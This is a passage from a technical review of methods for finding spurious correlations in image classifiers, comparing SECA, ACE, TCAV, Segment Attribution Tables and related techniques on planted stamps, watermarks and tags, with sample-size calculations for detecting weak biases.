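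Balayn and colleagues again seem to have swapped the classes when they write that, in the unmodified network, having stripes and no light is associated with vans, with a V of 0.44. For that to be true, at least about a third of the vans would need a salient stripe and no salient light. For "stripe" to be linked to ambulances at 0.50 as well, over four fifths of the ambulances would need both a salient stripe and a salient light. "Light" should then be one of the strongest concepts for this network, unless it was also common on vans, but it is not on the list. Most likely, stripes without a light also indicated an ambulance.

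### How ACE did

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE on the pedestrians without stamps, the fish and the vehicles. They report no ACE results for D1 to D4, the datasets with the clearest answers. ACE might have grouped the yellow dates in D2, since they look much alike. The combination in D3 would have been harder for ACE to find, because it depends on whether a city name and a time are both present, and ACE processes one fragment at a time.

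These are the results for the biased networks. ACE's numbers are TCAV scores, which are not on the same scale as V:

| Network | SECA (V) | ACE (TCAV score) |
|---|---|---|
| D5, women | hair (0.71), black-hair (0.69) | dark grey hair or shirt (0.97 to 1); grey shirt or background (0.6 to 0.8) |
| D5, men | neck (0.61), cheek (0.48) | white or grey shirt, grey pavement or shirt (0.97 to 1); light brown skin (0.6 to 0.8) |
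| Fish | tench body (0.90), blue-water (0.71), grass (0.58) | white or light grey (0.99); white or beige (0.90) |
| Vehicles | light (0.61), cross (0.39), road (0.32) | car side, sky or road (1); letters, black chassis (0.98); white background (0.91) |

SECA's explanations are clearly easier to use for D5 and the fish. "White or beige" could be a plate, a hand or a face, so a developer would not know which photographs to collect. But ACE partly detected the orientation bias. Its clusters include hair for women and skin for men, and Balayn and colleagues accept that these partly reflect what they planted. In the vehicle task, ACE's list arguably contains more of the expected background (sky, road and a white background) than SECA's, although some of these share a cluster with parts of the vehicle.

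ACE's apparent performance depends heavily on who names its clusters, and here the namers were Balayn and colleagues, who developed the competing method, SECA. They kept only the clusters they could recognise, which meant finding the concept in at least five of ten example patches. Soilis's thesis used a looser rule, accepting an object that appeared in three of ten. When the patches showed different objects, Soilis assumed that ACE had picked up a colour and recorded only the colour. If Balayn and colleagues did the same, their finding that ACE mostly identifies colours partly results from the naming rule. SECA's annotators, by contrast, saw each region in its photograph and had agreed on their vocabulary beforehand. In a fairer test, outsiders would name both sets of regions without knowing which method produced them.

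Balayn and colleagues were more generous to ACE on significance. They state that they kept only clusters with a p-value under 0.05, but the shark clusters in their table match ones in the thesis for which Soilis reports a p-value of 0.066. By their own rule, those clusters should have been left out.

Some of ACE's trouble with pedestrians may come from the size of the pictures, which are only 75 pixels square. ACE's finest setting cuts each one into 80 segments, which average about 70 pixels, or roughly 8 by 8. When ACE enlarges a segment that small, little except colour survives. But the fish photographs were larger, and their clusters were also mixed. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues describe similar problems with automatic extraction in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, warning that random cropping, or segmentation that ignores the network's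 activations, can produce many noisy concepts. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrugge (2025) replaces ACE's segmentation with a newer model and masks the rest of the image instead of enlarging segments, because enlarging them adds noise.

ACE and SECA also measure different things. ACE scores concepts by whether they raise the score of one class, while SECA ranks them by how well they separate the classes in the sample. In the unmodified vehicle network, "black" had a TCAV score of 1.0 for ambulances. Annotators had named it in 83 per cent of the ambulances and 75 per cent of the vans, so its V was only 0.09. Both results can be correct, since a network choosing among 1,000 classes may use black tyres and bumpers to recognise vehicles in general. Soilis points out that sorting SECA's concepts by how often they occur in a class would give a list more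 like ACE's. V is the more suitable measure for a planted bias that separates two classes, so SECA has an advantage in these tests that is unrelated to how well either method finds concepts.

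## How rare or weak can a bias be before it is missed?

Every photograph in SECA's stamped datasets carried a stamp, so even a small sample contained many examples. A bias that nobody planted may affect only a few images of a class, or it may appear often in every class and only slightly more often in one. Whether SECA can find such a bias depends first on how many images the annotators label.

### What 300 labelled images can detect

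Balayn and colleagues labelled 800 images for each of their three tasks and drew 400 of them as a reference set. They drew samples of 20 to 400 images from the other 400, ran SECA on each, and compared the resulting concepts with those from the reference set. They repeated this ten times. They measured recall and precision as in the crowd study, but used the concepts from the reference set instead of the trained annotators' concepts.

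A sample of 100 images was enough to find concepts with a Cramér's V above 0.4. For concepts above 0.2, recall was at least 0.9 with 200 images and close to 1 with 300. Many concepts below 0.2 were still missed with 400. The average error in V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300, although single concepts can vary more than that, as "long-hair" did in Soilis's repeated analyses.

A short calculation leads to similar limits. With $n$ images and two classes, where chi-square has to exceed 3.84, the smallest V that passes and the true V that a sample will detect 80 per cent of the time are

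$$V_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.84}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad V_{80\%} \approx \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The extra 0.84 is a safety margin. A concept whose true V is exactly at the first limit passes only about half the time, because its measured V falls below the limit by chance in the other half of samples.

| Labelled images | Smallest V that passes | True V detected 80% of the time |
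|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With three classes, as in the fish task, the limits for 300 images are slightly higher, at 0.14 and 0.18. This fits the finding that only concepts above 0.2 are reliable with 200 to 300 images.

Some of the concepts below 0.2 are probably irrelevant, as Balayn and colleagues suspect, but others may be real and too weak to be detected in both the sample and the reference. With two classes, a true V of 0.1 passes the test in about 41 per cent of samples of 300 and 52 per cent of samples of 400. Such a concept counts as missed if it appears only in the reference and as wrong if it appears only in the sample. This may be why precision fell as the samples grew, from 1 for the smallest to 0.93 with 200 images and 0.90 with 300. Larger samples pick up more weak concepts, and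 the reference has only an even chance of containing each one.

The study also measures agreement between two samples, not correctness, so anything the saliency maps wrongly highlight in both, such as the coats next to the stamps, counts as a success.

Detecting weaker concepts takes much more work. The detection limits are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving them takes four times as many images. At the crowd workers' average pace, with three workers per image, 300 images take 42 hours of work and 1,200 take 168.

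### How rare is a V of 0.2?

Suppose a sample has 150 images from each of two classes, and a watermark appears in only one of the classes. If annotators name the watermark in 4 images, it just passes the chi-square test. However, that test is unreliable with such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly, would require 6 images. To reach SECA's cut-off of 0.2, annotators have to name the watermark in 12 images, or 8 per cent of the class.

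The number of watermarked images varies from sample to sample, so a bias at 8 per cent would often yield fewer than 12 images. To reach 12 in four samples out of five, annotators would have to name the watermark in about 10 per cent of the class. They also miss some marks. If they name about three quarters of them, as with the white years in D2, the watermark would have to be on about 13 per cent of the images.

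A common feature can be just as hard to detect. A watermark on 60 per cent of one class and 40 per cent of the other also has a V of 0.2, although it appears on half of all images.

Networks can learn a bias from far fewer examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few images of one class in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole picture, one to three planted images were enough to increase this count significantly. Small patterns generally had less effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, every network scored between 87.6 and 89.3 per cent, with or without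 planted images.

The same can happen with natural features. Yang and colleagues removed all photographs with a certain setting, such as autumn, from a training set, then put back ten that showed one kind of object. In five of nine trials, those ten photographs made the network misclassify significantly more pictures of other objects in that setting as that kind of object.

SECA would almost certainly miss a bias planted in ten of 50,000 images, because a random sample of 300 has about a 6 per cent chance of containing even one of them. An auditor could add the planted feature to many test images, but only after guessing what it is.

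### Averaging saliency over one known feature

Software can process many more images than people can, if someone specifies what to look for. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) studied the ink that doctors draw on skin to mark biopsy sites. In its 12,563 photographs of skin lesions, ink appeared in 48 per cent of the pictures of moles, 58 per cent of the melanomas and 76 per cent of the actinic keratoses (scaly patches caused by sun damage). This bias is weak, as ink would have a V of only 0.10 in a sample with equal numbers of moles and melanomas.

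A segmentation network outlined the ink in each photograph, and the researchers averaged the saliency of the inked pixels. They compared a classifier trained on the original photographs with one trained on a selection in which 66 per cent of every class had ink. If the first had learned to associate ink with certain diagnoses, its ink saliency should differ more from class to class. Its variance between classes was higher, at 0.007 against 0.003 for the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers instead counted how many of the most salient pixels were ink, one of the two saliency methods no longer distinguished the classifiers.

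Pfau and colleagues got a clearer result when they replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The classifier trained on the original photographs kept its diagnosis for 52 per cent of the images. The one trained on the balanced selection switched to "other" for 79 per cent, which is more sensible when no lesion is visible. The first classifier had probably learned something from the ink, and the averaged saliency gave only a faint sign of it.

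### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, extended this idea to many features at once. They point out that Global Saliency handles a single feature chosen in advance, and that a score such as 15 means little without other scores for comparison. Their earlier method, from *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), edited named parts of an image and counted how often the prediction changed. It was slow because the network had to classify every edited image. For some images, no edit changed the prediction.

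A Segment Attribution Table (SAT) needs no edits. A user lists parts in words, such as "eyes" or "mane", and DINO-X, an open-vocabulary segmentation model, outlines them wherever it finds them. For each segment $i$, the SAT records the mean saliency:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y} \, A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}}$$

Here $A_{x,y}$ is the saliency of the pixel at position $(x,y)$, and the mask $M_i$ is 1 inside the segment and 0 outside. Some saliency methods give negative values, so Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of each segment's mean. Because they average first, positive and negative values within a segment partly cancel out. They then rank the segments in each image, with 1 for the highest absolute mean.

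Ranking segments by mean saliency places small, intense segments higher. In one published table, "watermark" averages 0.0135 and "mane" 0.0051. If the mane covers five times as many pixels as the watermark, it has nearly twice the total saliency but still ranks lower.

Hinns and Martens use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare two parts across many images. The test takes the difference between the two parts in each image, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same part. Holm's correction accounts for the number of pairs compared. They tried this method with a standard ImageNet classifier on 100 hand-picked photographs of Chihuahuas, using twelve parts that ChatGPT suggested and they edited. The eyes ranked first, followed by other parts of the face, and the ears and the head did not differ significantly.

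Rare features cause a problem for this test because it needs a value for every part in every image. If DINO-X doesn't find a part, the SAT ranks it last. Suppose DINO-X finds eight body parts in each of 100 zebra photographs, and a watermark in 15 of them. Even if the watermark ranks first in all 15, it ranks ninth in the other 85, for an average of 7.8. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that this can hide rare cases, so they also report each part's average rank over only the images that contain it, along with the number of such images. The watermark's average would then be 1, which reveals the rare feature, but the significance test doesn't apply to this average.

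### The watermark experiment

Hinns and Martens tested how common a bias has to be before a SAT reveals it. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras in ImageNet photographs, and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures, changing the share of watermarked zebras for each network. The watermarks varied in text but not in colour or size. The test set had a clean version and a "fully watermarked" one. The watermarks in the second version must have been on the zebras only, because a network that relied entirely on them scored 100 per cent.

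The watermark stood out in the SATs once about 15 per cent of the training zebras carried it, which is 7.5 per cent of all the training images. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25 per cent:

| Watermarked zebras in training | Average rank of the watermark | Accuracy gained when test zebras carry it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 2.3 | 3.6 points |
| highest share tested | about 1.5 | 50 points |

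At the highest share, the network called every clean picture a horse. At lower shares it also relied on real features, and the eyes ranked high throughout. This result matters in practice because a well-known watermark in Pascal VOC, another public image collection, appears on only about 20 per cent of the horse photographs.

The comparison with accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the watermark pointed to the right answer, so it could only help with zebras that the network would otherwise have misclassified. If a network recognises 95 per cent of clean zebras, watermarks can raise its accuracy over both classes by at most 2.5 points, however strongly it responds to them. Testing on watermarked horses would have been much more sensitive and might have exposed the shortcut at 15 per cent or earlier.

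*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* planted a coloured patch in the corner of 0 to 100 per cent of the training pictures of dogs, at 17 levels, and then added the patch to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common, the networks soon began to mistake these ships for dogs, but they still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it, so the ship test was more sensitive. The paper's explanations, which highlight pixels in influential training images, also focused more on the patch as it became more common. The paper checked this on only five test images per level, too few to set a precise threshold.

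Hinns and Martens also made the watermark easy to find by putting "watermark" on DINO-X's list of twelve parts, in place of "neck". A user who didn't suspect a watermark would probably not list it as a part of a zebra, and the SAT would then have no row for it. DINO-X can choose the parts itself, but the experiment didn't test whether it would pick out an unexpected watermark. Every test zebra carried a watermark, so the experiment shows how common a bias must be in training for the network's reliance on it to become visible. It doesn't show whether a SAT would reveal a watermark that appeared on only 15 per cent of the test images. Hinns and Martens's 15 per cent refers to training images, so it isn't comparable with the 10 to 13 per cent calculated for SECA, which refers to the images that annotators label.

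Watermarks can also attract saliency when a network has learned nothing from them. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, on half of each species, or on no images. The first group learned the shortcut. Yet all five saliency methods gave watermarks in test images roughly twice the average saliency in all three groups. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly distributed in training explained at most 3 per cent of the variation. Networks trained without watermarks gave them the most saliency.

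The horse and zebra experiment is partly protected against this because all the networks were tested on the same pictures, so the watermark's rise in rank must come from differences between the networks. But an auditor normally has only one network, and a high rank for the watermark in a single SAT would be weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Comparing a biased network with a less biased one

Hinns and Martens made such a comparison on BAR, the dataset in which each action is paired with a typical place. They trained one network on the biased photographs. They trained a second network of the same design on those photographs mixed with some of the unbiased test photographs, and randomly cropped and flipped its training images. They compared the seven highest-scoring segments for climbing, diving and fishing.

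As expected, the person scored higher in the less biased network for all three actions, and places such as rock, water and sea generally scored lower. But the person came first in only one of the six charts, so even the less biased network seemed to depend heavily on the surroundings. This is plausible, since most of its training photographs still had the bias.

These charts show raw saliency instead of ranks, so comparing the networks is risky. Pfau and colleagues found that two classifiers with about the same confidence could have different distributions of saliency, and concluded that each classifier's values need to be normalised separately. A change in the order of the segments is safer evidence than a change in the length of a bar. The cropping and flipping may also have contributed to the difference.

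*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that avoids the problem of scale by using only ranks and doesn't need named segments. OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by average saliency for three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as gender. If the tested network has taken a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's even after controlling for the balanced network's ranking. A partial correlation measures this remaining resemblance.

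One test of OSCAR weakened a planted link between blond hair and gender in steps. At first, only 0.5 per cent of the training faces went against the link, and the partial correlation for one network design was 0.96. As the share of exceptions rose from 10 to 40 per cent (V fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in the training data), the correlation dropped and eventually became negative. On chest X-rays with a planted link between sex and a lung condition, it fell towards zero. The measure therefore responds to the strength of a bias as well as its presence. But OSCAR returns regions, not concepts, and it requires labels for the suspected attribute and images that line up with one another. Cropped faces and X-rays line up well enough, but photographs of people climbing and diving would not.

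## When do the explanations overlook a bias or report one the model does not use?

SECA's only evidence that a network uses a stamp is that the saliency map highlights it, and a map can highlight a stamp by accident.

Suppose every photograph of a woman has a stamp and no photograph of a man does. The network ignores the stamps, relies on hair and clothes, and classifies everyone correctly. The saliency maps are imperfect and happen to cover the stamp in a share $q$ of the women's photographs, where annotators name it. With $n$ photographs, half from each class, the counts are:

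| | Predicted female | Predicted male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stamp" named | $qn/2$ | 0 | $qn/2$ |
| "stamp" not named | $(1-q)n/2$ | $n/2$ | $(2-q)n/2$ |

The expected counts are $qn/4$ per class in the top row and $(2-q)n/4$ in the bottom one. Every cell is off by $qn/4$, so

$$\chi^2 = 2 \cdot \frac{(qn/4)^2}{qn/4} + 2 \cdot \frac{(qn/4)^2}{(2-q)n/4} = \frac{qn}{2-q}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}}$$

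This formula also gave the highest possible V for the stamps in D4, and it does not depend on whether the network uses the stamp. At $q = 0.3$, V is 0.42, about twice SECA's cut-off of 0.2. In a sample of 300, the stamp is then named in 45 photographs, the p-value is below one in a trillion and the lift is the highest possible. A stamp in 8 per cent of the women's photographs is enough to reach the cut-off. Neither labelling more images nor applying Holm's correction helps, because the association is real.

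For SECA to get a V of 0.93 for "hour" in D1, the maps would have to cover the time in about 93 per cent of the relevant photographs, which is hard to attribute to chance. Soilis's accuracy figures also show that those networks used the stamps. An auditor who gets a V of 0.42 for an unfamiliar network has neither such a high value nor accuracy figures that show what the network used.

One check is to draw random regions the same size as the salient ones and count how often they cover the stamp. If they also cover it 30 per cent of the time, the 0.42 is not useful evidence. Laying each saliency map over a different photograph is a worse check when the stamp is always in the same corner, because if the network relies on the stamp, every map may highlight that corner.

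The auditor cannot use random regions to detect a map's general tendency to highlight text or sharp edges. That requires a control model of the same design, trained on photographs in which men and women have stamps equally often. If the suspect network's maps cover the stamp in 90 per cent of the women's photographs and the control's maps in 30 per cent, the gap is evidence that the suspect network relies on the stamp. If both cover it in 90 per cent, V is about 0.90 for both networks and is not evidence of reliance. The auditor can also put stamps on new photographs at random. V then falls to around zero if the network ignores the stamps, however often the maps cover them.

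### How often do maps cover a mark the network ignores?

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that saliency maps often highlight a feature the network does not use. Their networks trained on biased pictures of cats and dogs did use the watermark, scoring 0.92 when the bias was present in the test pictures and 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much saliency the watermark area received, far more than what the network had learned about watermarks did. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve a network, produced similar maps.

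Watermarks also received much less saliency when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. This result may not apply to SECA, because they did not test SmoothGrad. Some of the five methods they tested multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which SmoothGrad doesn't do.

A worked example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares a network trained with a marker in the corner of one class's pictures with a network that never saw the marker. The biased network classified 98 per cent of pictures correctly with the marker and 63 per cent without it. On marked pictures, the brightest point of its saliency map fell on the marker 96 per cent of the time, while the other network's rarely did. The brightest point is a stricter test than the average saliency that Clark and colleagues measured. SECA's annotators box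 every salient region, not just the brightest point, so they are more likely to raise false alarms than the textbook's comparison suggests.

The same example shows how an annotator can fail to name a real bias. On pictures without the marker, the biased network's map still peaked in the empty corner 56 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent with Grad-CAM, which computes importance on the coarse grid of a late layer. An annotator would find nothing there to name, as happened with the missing times in D1. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports a similar failure. A network that had learned to rely on a planted patch misclassified a picture without one, and Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause because the patch was only in the training images.

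### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues measured both kinds of error directly, using three tasks. The first was to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, with 12,282 images for training and the hospital tag only on the pre-puberty group. The second was to sort knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, with 5,778 images for training. The third was to recognise ten dog breeds. For each condition, the researchers trained five networks from different random settings and used the spurious score to confirm which ones relied on the tag, the stripes or the blurred background.

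They tested three families of explanation: saliency maps, TCAV, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. For saliency, they compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which rates how alike two images look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the table highlights only the planted feature. These are the results for SmoothGrad, the method SECA uses:

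| Feature | Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | biased network on tagged images, ideal map | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Tag | normal network on tagged images, ideal map | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Tag | biased and normal networks on tagged images | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Tag | biased and normal networks on untagged images | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Blur | biased network on blurred images, ideal map | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

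Maps from networks that ignore the tag (second row) are almost as close to the ideal as maps from networks that rely on it (first row), so a close match is weak evidence that a network uses the tag. For knees the difference is 0.01. With plain gradients on the dogs, the normal networks' maps were closer to the ideal than the biased networks' (0.76 against 0.71). Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, matched the ideal map best on all three tasks but also tended to produce the most false alarms.

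The maps missed the blur bias even though the researchers knew where to look. A blur covers the whole background and shares its pixels with everything else there. Delzer and Bender point out that heatmaps have this problem with any overlapping features, such as a background texture and a colour cast. They suggest grouping images by importance scores from deeper layers, where such features are often easier to separate.

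The fourth row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps would not alert this person, but their numbers support this less clearly than they suggest. They take high similarity between the maps of biased and normal networks to mean that nothing looks wrong, yet the similarity is only 0.33 to 0.41, which is weak. The maps of two normal networks might differ just as much, so the figures need that comparison. An auditor also rarely has a normal network to compare with. Finally, an auditor who doesn't know about a bias may still see images that contain it. A random sample of 300 of these hand X-rays would include many tags, and SECA's tally would then make the tag hard to miss.

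### TCAV raised fewer false alarms

For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues used concepts for the parts of the hand that radiologists check when estimating age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and added concepts for the planted features. When they tested for the planted features directly, TCAV detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur.

When the list of concepts omitted the planted feature, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between biased and normal networks. A network that had switched from relying on finger joints to relying on the hospital tag still had ordinary-looking scores for finger joints. TCAV can therefore confirm a suspected bias toward a visible feature, but it doesn't reveal a bias that nobody has thought to test for.

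TCAV was better than saliency at avoiding false alarms, since its results did not suggest that normal networks relied on the planted features. This conclusion is less secure than the saliency results because Adebayo and colleagues report only whether each significance test found a difference, and their interpretation of the tests doesn't quite match their definitions.

ACE is supposed to remove the need to supply concepts, so they also checked its first step, segmentation. The software put the tag in its own segment in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. They didn't run the rest of ACE, but a feature that never becomes a segment cannot form its own cluster.

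The rankings of training images had a different weakness. For a tagged X-ray, a biased network's top-ranked training images were more likely to be tagged and to come from the right class. A user who checks only whether the classes match would trust the biased network more.

### Two hundred people judge the networks

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible planted features and the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

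| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Biased network, not told | Biased network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been told what to look for and who saw TCAV scores rejected the biased network. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations is effective when the bias is unknown. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the network, but SmoothGrad and TCAV did make people who had not been told what to look for less sure of it. Each lowered their median rating of the biased network from 4 to 3, and the researchers report both results as statistically significant.

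SECA has not been tested this way, so it is unknown whether a developer who reads its ranked list would reject a biased network.

### A reply: sorting networks by their explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across types of explanation. To show this, they built an explainer that outputs only random noise. On simple pictures of hearts and ovals with a planted stripe, its heatmaps scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, against 1.000 for a perfect explainer. This casts doubt on some of the SSIM figures above, including those that suggest false alarms, though similarity scores probably behave differently on X-rays and photographs of dogs.

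Their alternative is to train a classifier on the explanations themselves. For each planted feature (a corner square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 biased and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict, from a single explanation, whether it came from a biased network. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where 0.5 is chance level.

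The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss $\ell$, measured in bits, is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}\left(E_{\text{biased}},\, E_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were usually not good enough for this estimate, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

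Heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 1.00, rankings of training images between 0.68 and 0.89, and a concept-based method between 0.57 and 0.74. On one of the two datasets, the classifier identified biased networks almost perfectly from heatmaps of images from unrelated classes that had no planted feature. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would reveal the bias to a person.

This shows that explanations contain some information about a planted bias, contrary to the claim that they carry none. It doesn't show that an auditor could find an unknown bias. Nobody described the bias to the classifier, but it needed explanations from 140 networks with known labels, all trained with or without the same planted feature. An auditor with one network and no suspected bias would have no such examples to train a classifier on. The classifier also gives only a yes or no, and may respond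 to some side effect of biased training without locating the square or the stripe. The concept-based method predicts a fixed list of concepts from the network's activations, so its low score is little evidence about SECA.

### Concept vectors that track the wrong feature

TCAV's good record on false alarms depends on its vectors representing the intended concepts. Researchers usually check this by testing how well the linear classifier used to compute a vector separates new images with the concept from images without it. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that this check is unreliable.

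They used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object. To get a vector for "horse", they trained a linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then took 50 images without horses that the classifier had mistaken for horse images, presumably many of them pastures, and used these as the positive examples for a second classifier, which had no horses in its training images. Averaged over all 148 concepts, classifiers trained this second way still recognised the real concept 74 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the normal ones.

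The two vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the 0.62 results from the procedure itself, because the first classifier chose the images used to train the second.

A separate test doesn't have this problem. When the researchers kept the objects but replaced the backgrounds with random ones, the accuracy of normal classifiers fell from 83 to 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. Some of the drop is probably because pasted pictures look unnatural. But the accuracy of classifiers trained on outlines of the objects fell only from 63 to 59 per cent, so unnatural pictures don't explain the whole drop. The outline-trained classifiers did worse on ordinary images, probably because they relied less on the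 background.

A concept vector that mixes horses with pasture can cause either error. If a network recognises horses by the grass, a high TCAV score for "horse" reassures the user and hides the shortcut. If the network recognises the animal itself, a vector for "grass" learned from pictures of grazing horses may suggest a shortcut that doesn't exist.

The vectors still have some use. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for most unrelated classes. But in several late layers, the dog breeds didn't stand out from other classes, so the researchers advise against choosing a layer by classification accuracy alone.

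In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in vectors used to outline a concept within an image. They pasted objects onto ten kinds of background and measured how well the predicted outlines overlapped the true ones, averaging over seven networks. For boats, the overlap was 38 per cent lower in front of machinery and 21 per cent higher on open land than it was on arbitrary backgrounds.

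They warn in particular that wild animals are harder to detect on roads, but the differences they report for animals there are small. The overlap for red foxes was 0.9 per cent lower with one method and 2.4 per cent lower with another, and for cows and sheep it was slightly higher with the first method. The overlap for street signs fell by 9.7 per cent with the first method, which is more surprising because signs belong on roads. The large drops in front of machinery affected nearly every concept, so busy textures may make outlining harder in general.

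A simple remedy is to train the vectors on objects with random backgrounds. Vectors trained this way did clearly better on varied backgrounds and only slightly worse on the original images. One new background per training image was enough.

### Same network, different example images

Concept vectors also depend on where the example images come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier once with labelled images from ADE20k and once with labelled images from Pascal, both public datasets. For 32 concepts that a linear classifier could learn reasonably well from either dataset, the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

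Other kinds of explanation changed as well. The leading concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A method that labels individual units of the network gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units, including one labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. An auditor who used only one collection would see no sign that the explanation depended on that choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data. SECA does this by sampling from the dataset itself, but its sample then also contains the dataset's biases, which makes the false alarm at the start of this section possible.

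They also question whether networks learn the concepts that appear in explanations. The concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, with a median score of 7.6 per cent against 37.5 per cent for scene classes. The class "bathroom", for instance, was easier to learn than the concepts "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of an existing network. Still, if a network recognises a bathroom more reliably than a toilet, an explanation that derives the bathroom from the toilet may have the order wrong.

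Long lists of concepts also lead people to make errors. In a study with 125 people, participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in an image when they had 8 to check and 57 per cent when they had 32.

### Do the concepts reproduce the network's output?

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test explanations by trying to compute the network's scores from them. Their measure, SURF, applies to methods that find concept vectors automatically and give each one an importance. If $P_{i,k}(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ in the network's final activations $h$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, the explanation predicts the class score

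$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P_{i,k}(h)$$

SURF compares these predictions with the real scores for every class, not just the winning one. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities, $\hat{p}_i$ and $p_i$, and averages half their total difference over $N$ images:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{x} \sum_i \left| p_i(x) - \hat{p}_i(x) \right|$$

The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch.

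Kumar and Ahuja prefer this to tests that delete a concept and check how the output changes. It is often unclear how to delete a concept completely without disturbing others. The altered input may also be unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network's response may be uninformative.

They checked SURF and two earlier measures on explanations whose quality they knew. A perfect explanation used the weights of the network's own final layer. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. The measures from ICE and ConceptSHAP, two automatic methods, are shown here as the share of images for which the explanation led to the network's answer:

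| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

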